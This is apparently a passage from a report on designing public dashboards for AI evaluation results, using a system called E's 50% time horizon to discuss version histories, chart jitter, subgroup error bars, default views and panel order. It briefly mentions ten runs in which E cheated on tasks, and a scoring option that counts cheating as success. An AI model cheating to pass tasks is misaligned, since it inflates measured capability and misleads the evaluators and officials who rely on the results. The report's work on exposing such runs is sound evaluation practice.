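Each of the 320 squares links to its transcript. If a transcript is too dangerous to publish, its square links to a notice with the score, why the transcript was withheld and the name of any outside reviewer who has read it. A "random run" button lets readers start with a transcript that nobody selected. The ten cheating runs have a distinct outline, so readers can find them and judge whether they agree with the reviewers.

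#### Version history

| Version | Change | Results affected | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First publication | All 320 runs | 56 minutes |
| 1.1 | Scoring program had rejected correct answers in an unexpected number format | Six runs at one 64-minute web task | 64 minutes |
| 1.2 | Separate horizons for each subject added | None | 64 minutes |

Each version has its own permanent address and data file. Anyone who cited the 56-minute figure can see why it changed and which runs caused the change.

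### Crowded points and thin bins

A chart with one dot for each of E's 40 tasks would show only 20 distinct dots. For example, six four-minute tasks all have a success rate of 100% and would print as a single dot. Jitter separates them, but vertical jitter changes the apparent result. With eight runs, neighbouring success rates are 12.5 percentage points apart, so a shift of more than about 6 points makes a task appear to have one more or one fewer pass. It is safer to move the dots sideways, or stack them, without changing their heights. Since height shows the success rate, colour can mark the subject.

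Splitting the results reveals the misfit, but each residual is then based on only four tasks. The evaluator should show the number of tasks next to each point and calculate error bars from the variation between tasks. For web tasks at 64 minutes, the error bar runs from about 59% to 100%, which is still above the fitted 50%. If there are only one or two tasks of a given length, an error bar would be useless, and the dashboard should show the individual tasks instead.

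Splitting the results in more ways would also produce more false alarms. If the evaluator compared E's results across 20 unrelated groupings, about one would probably look significant at the 5% level by chance. The evaluator should therefore name the main groupings, such as subject, before seeing the results, and label any others as exploratory.

### The default view

Whoever builds a dashboard chooses what most people will see. Evaluation Cards opens in a summary mode that replaces a list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Researchers can switch to the detailed mode. According to UK AISI's *Task Views*, an evaluation's author can choose which columns Inspect's viewer shows and how it sorts the runs. This is convenient, but an author could also use it to put awkward results at the bottom.

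If readers rarely leave the default view, it isn't enough for E's misfit to be visible in a lower panel. Once the evaluator has found it, the headline should change:

*E's 50% time horizon is about 3 hours 20 minutes on web tasks and 20 minutes on reverse-engineering tasks. The combined figure of 64 minutes describes neither well.*

To make this depend less on the evaluator's goodwill, the page could print separate horizons at the top whenever the estimate for a group named in advance falls outside the headline interval. Small groups would sometimes trigger this rule by chance, so each separate horizon needs its own interval. For E, these intervals are roughly 2 to 6 hours and 11 to 37 minutes.

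There is little evidence on how people use evaluation dashboards. Reuel and colleagues based their two modes on interviews with policy and technical staff, recruited through their own networks. The paper gives the number of interviews as ten in some places and 12 in others. Interviewees generally liked the site, and one thought it would save a lot of time, but people can like a page and still misread it. A systematic usability study is still planned. No published study appears to have measured how many readers leave a dashboard's default view, so the advice to put a misfit in the headline is an untested precaution.

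A completeness badge can also mislead readers. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* shows a page that marks an AI system as 36% "DOCUMENTED", with 14 of 39 items reported. A hurried reader might take a high percentage as a sign of quality, or even of safety. Reuel and colleagues warn that the percentage measures only documentation, and a badly designed test can be well documented.

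### Silent recalculation

A page that recalculates its numbers whenever the data change stays up to date but no longer shows its earlier numbers. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, E's horizon rose by 14% although E had not changed. Without the version history, a journalist comparing an old article with the current page might report that E had improved.

The EvalEval Coalition avoids this by publishing dated snapshots. It never edits an old snapshot, so a correction appears only in a later one. When the meaning of a field or flag changes, the project's governance rules also require both versions to remain available for 90 days. METR's page lets readers choose between its two task suites. Neither practice needs much software, although someone has to record the old value before replacing it.

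The AI system can also change without notice. Kapoor and colleagues report that one hosting company replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version, under the same name, on the day the newer version was released. Another service could send successive requests to copies of a system that store numbers at different precision, which can alter the results. A version history should therefore include the dates of the runs, the company that hosted the system and the most exact version name available. These details would not reveal every replacement, but they would help explain a sudden jump in the results.

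### How many panels?

E's page has seven parts, and an evaluator could easily add costs, token budgets, comparisons with other systems and a trend chart. Each is reasonable to include, but together they could make the one result that matters hard to find. I don't expect a busy official to compare a dozen charts, so the dashboard should not depend on that.

The first screen should hold only the headline sentence, its interval and the chart of observed rates over the fitted curve. The residuals and the results per task come next, because they can overturn the headline. Scoring alternatives, transcripts and the version history can follow under collapsed headings that state their main finding, such as "Counting cheating as success raises the horizon to 81 minutes", so readers learn it without opening them. The evaluator can move a panel to an appendix if no plausible result in it would change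 the conclusion.

This order is also untested, but a trial would be easy to run. Researchers could show E's page to two groups, with the subject split in the headline for one and only in the residual panel for the other, then ask both how long a web task E can complete half the time. The right answer is about 3 hours 20 minutes. The share of the second group who answer "64 minutes" would show how often readers overlook a misfit that appears only in a lower panel.
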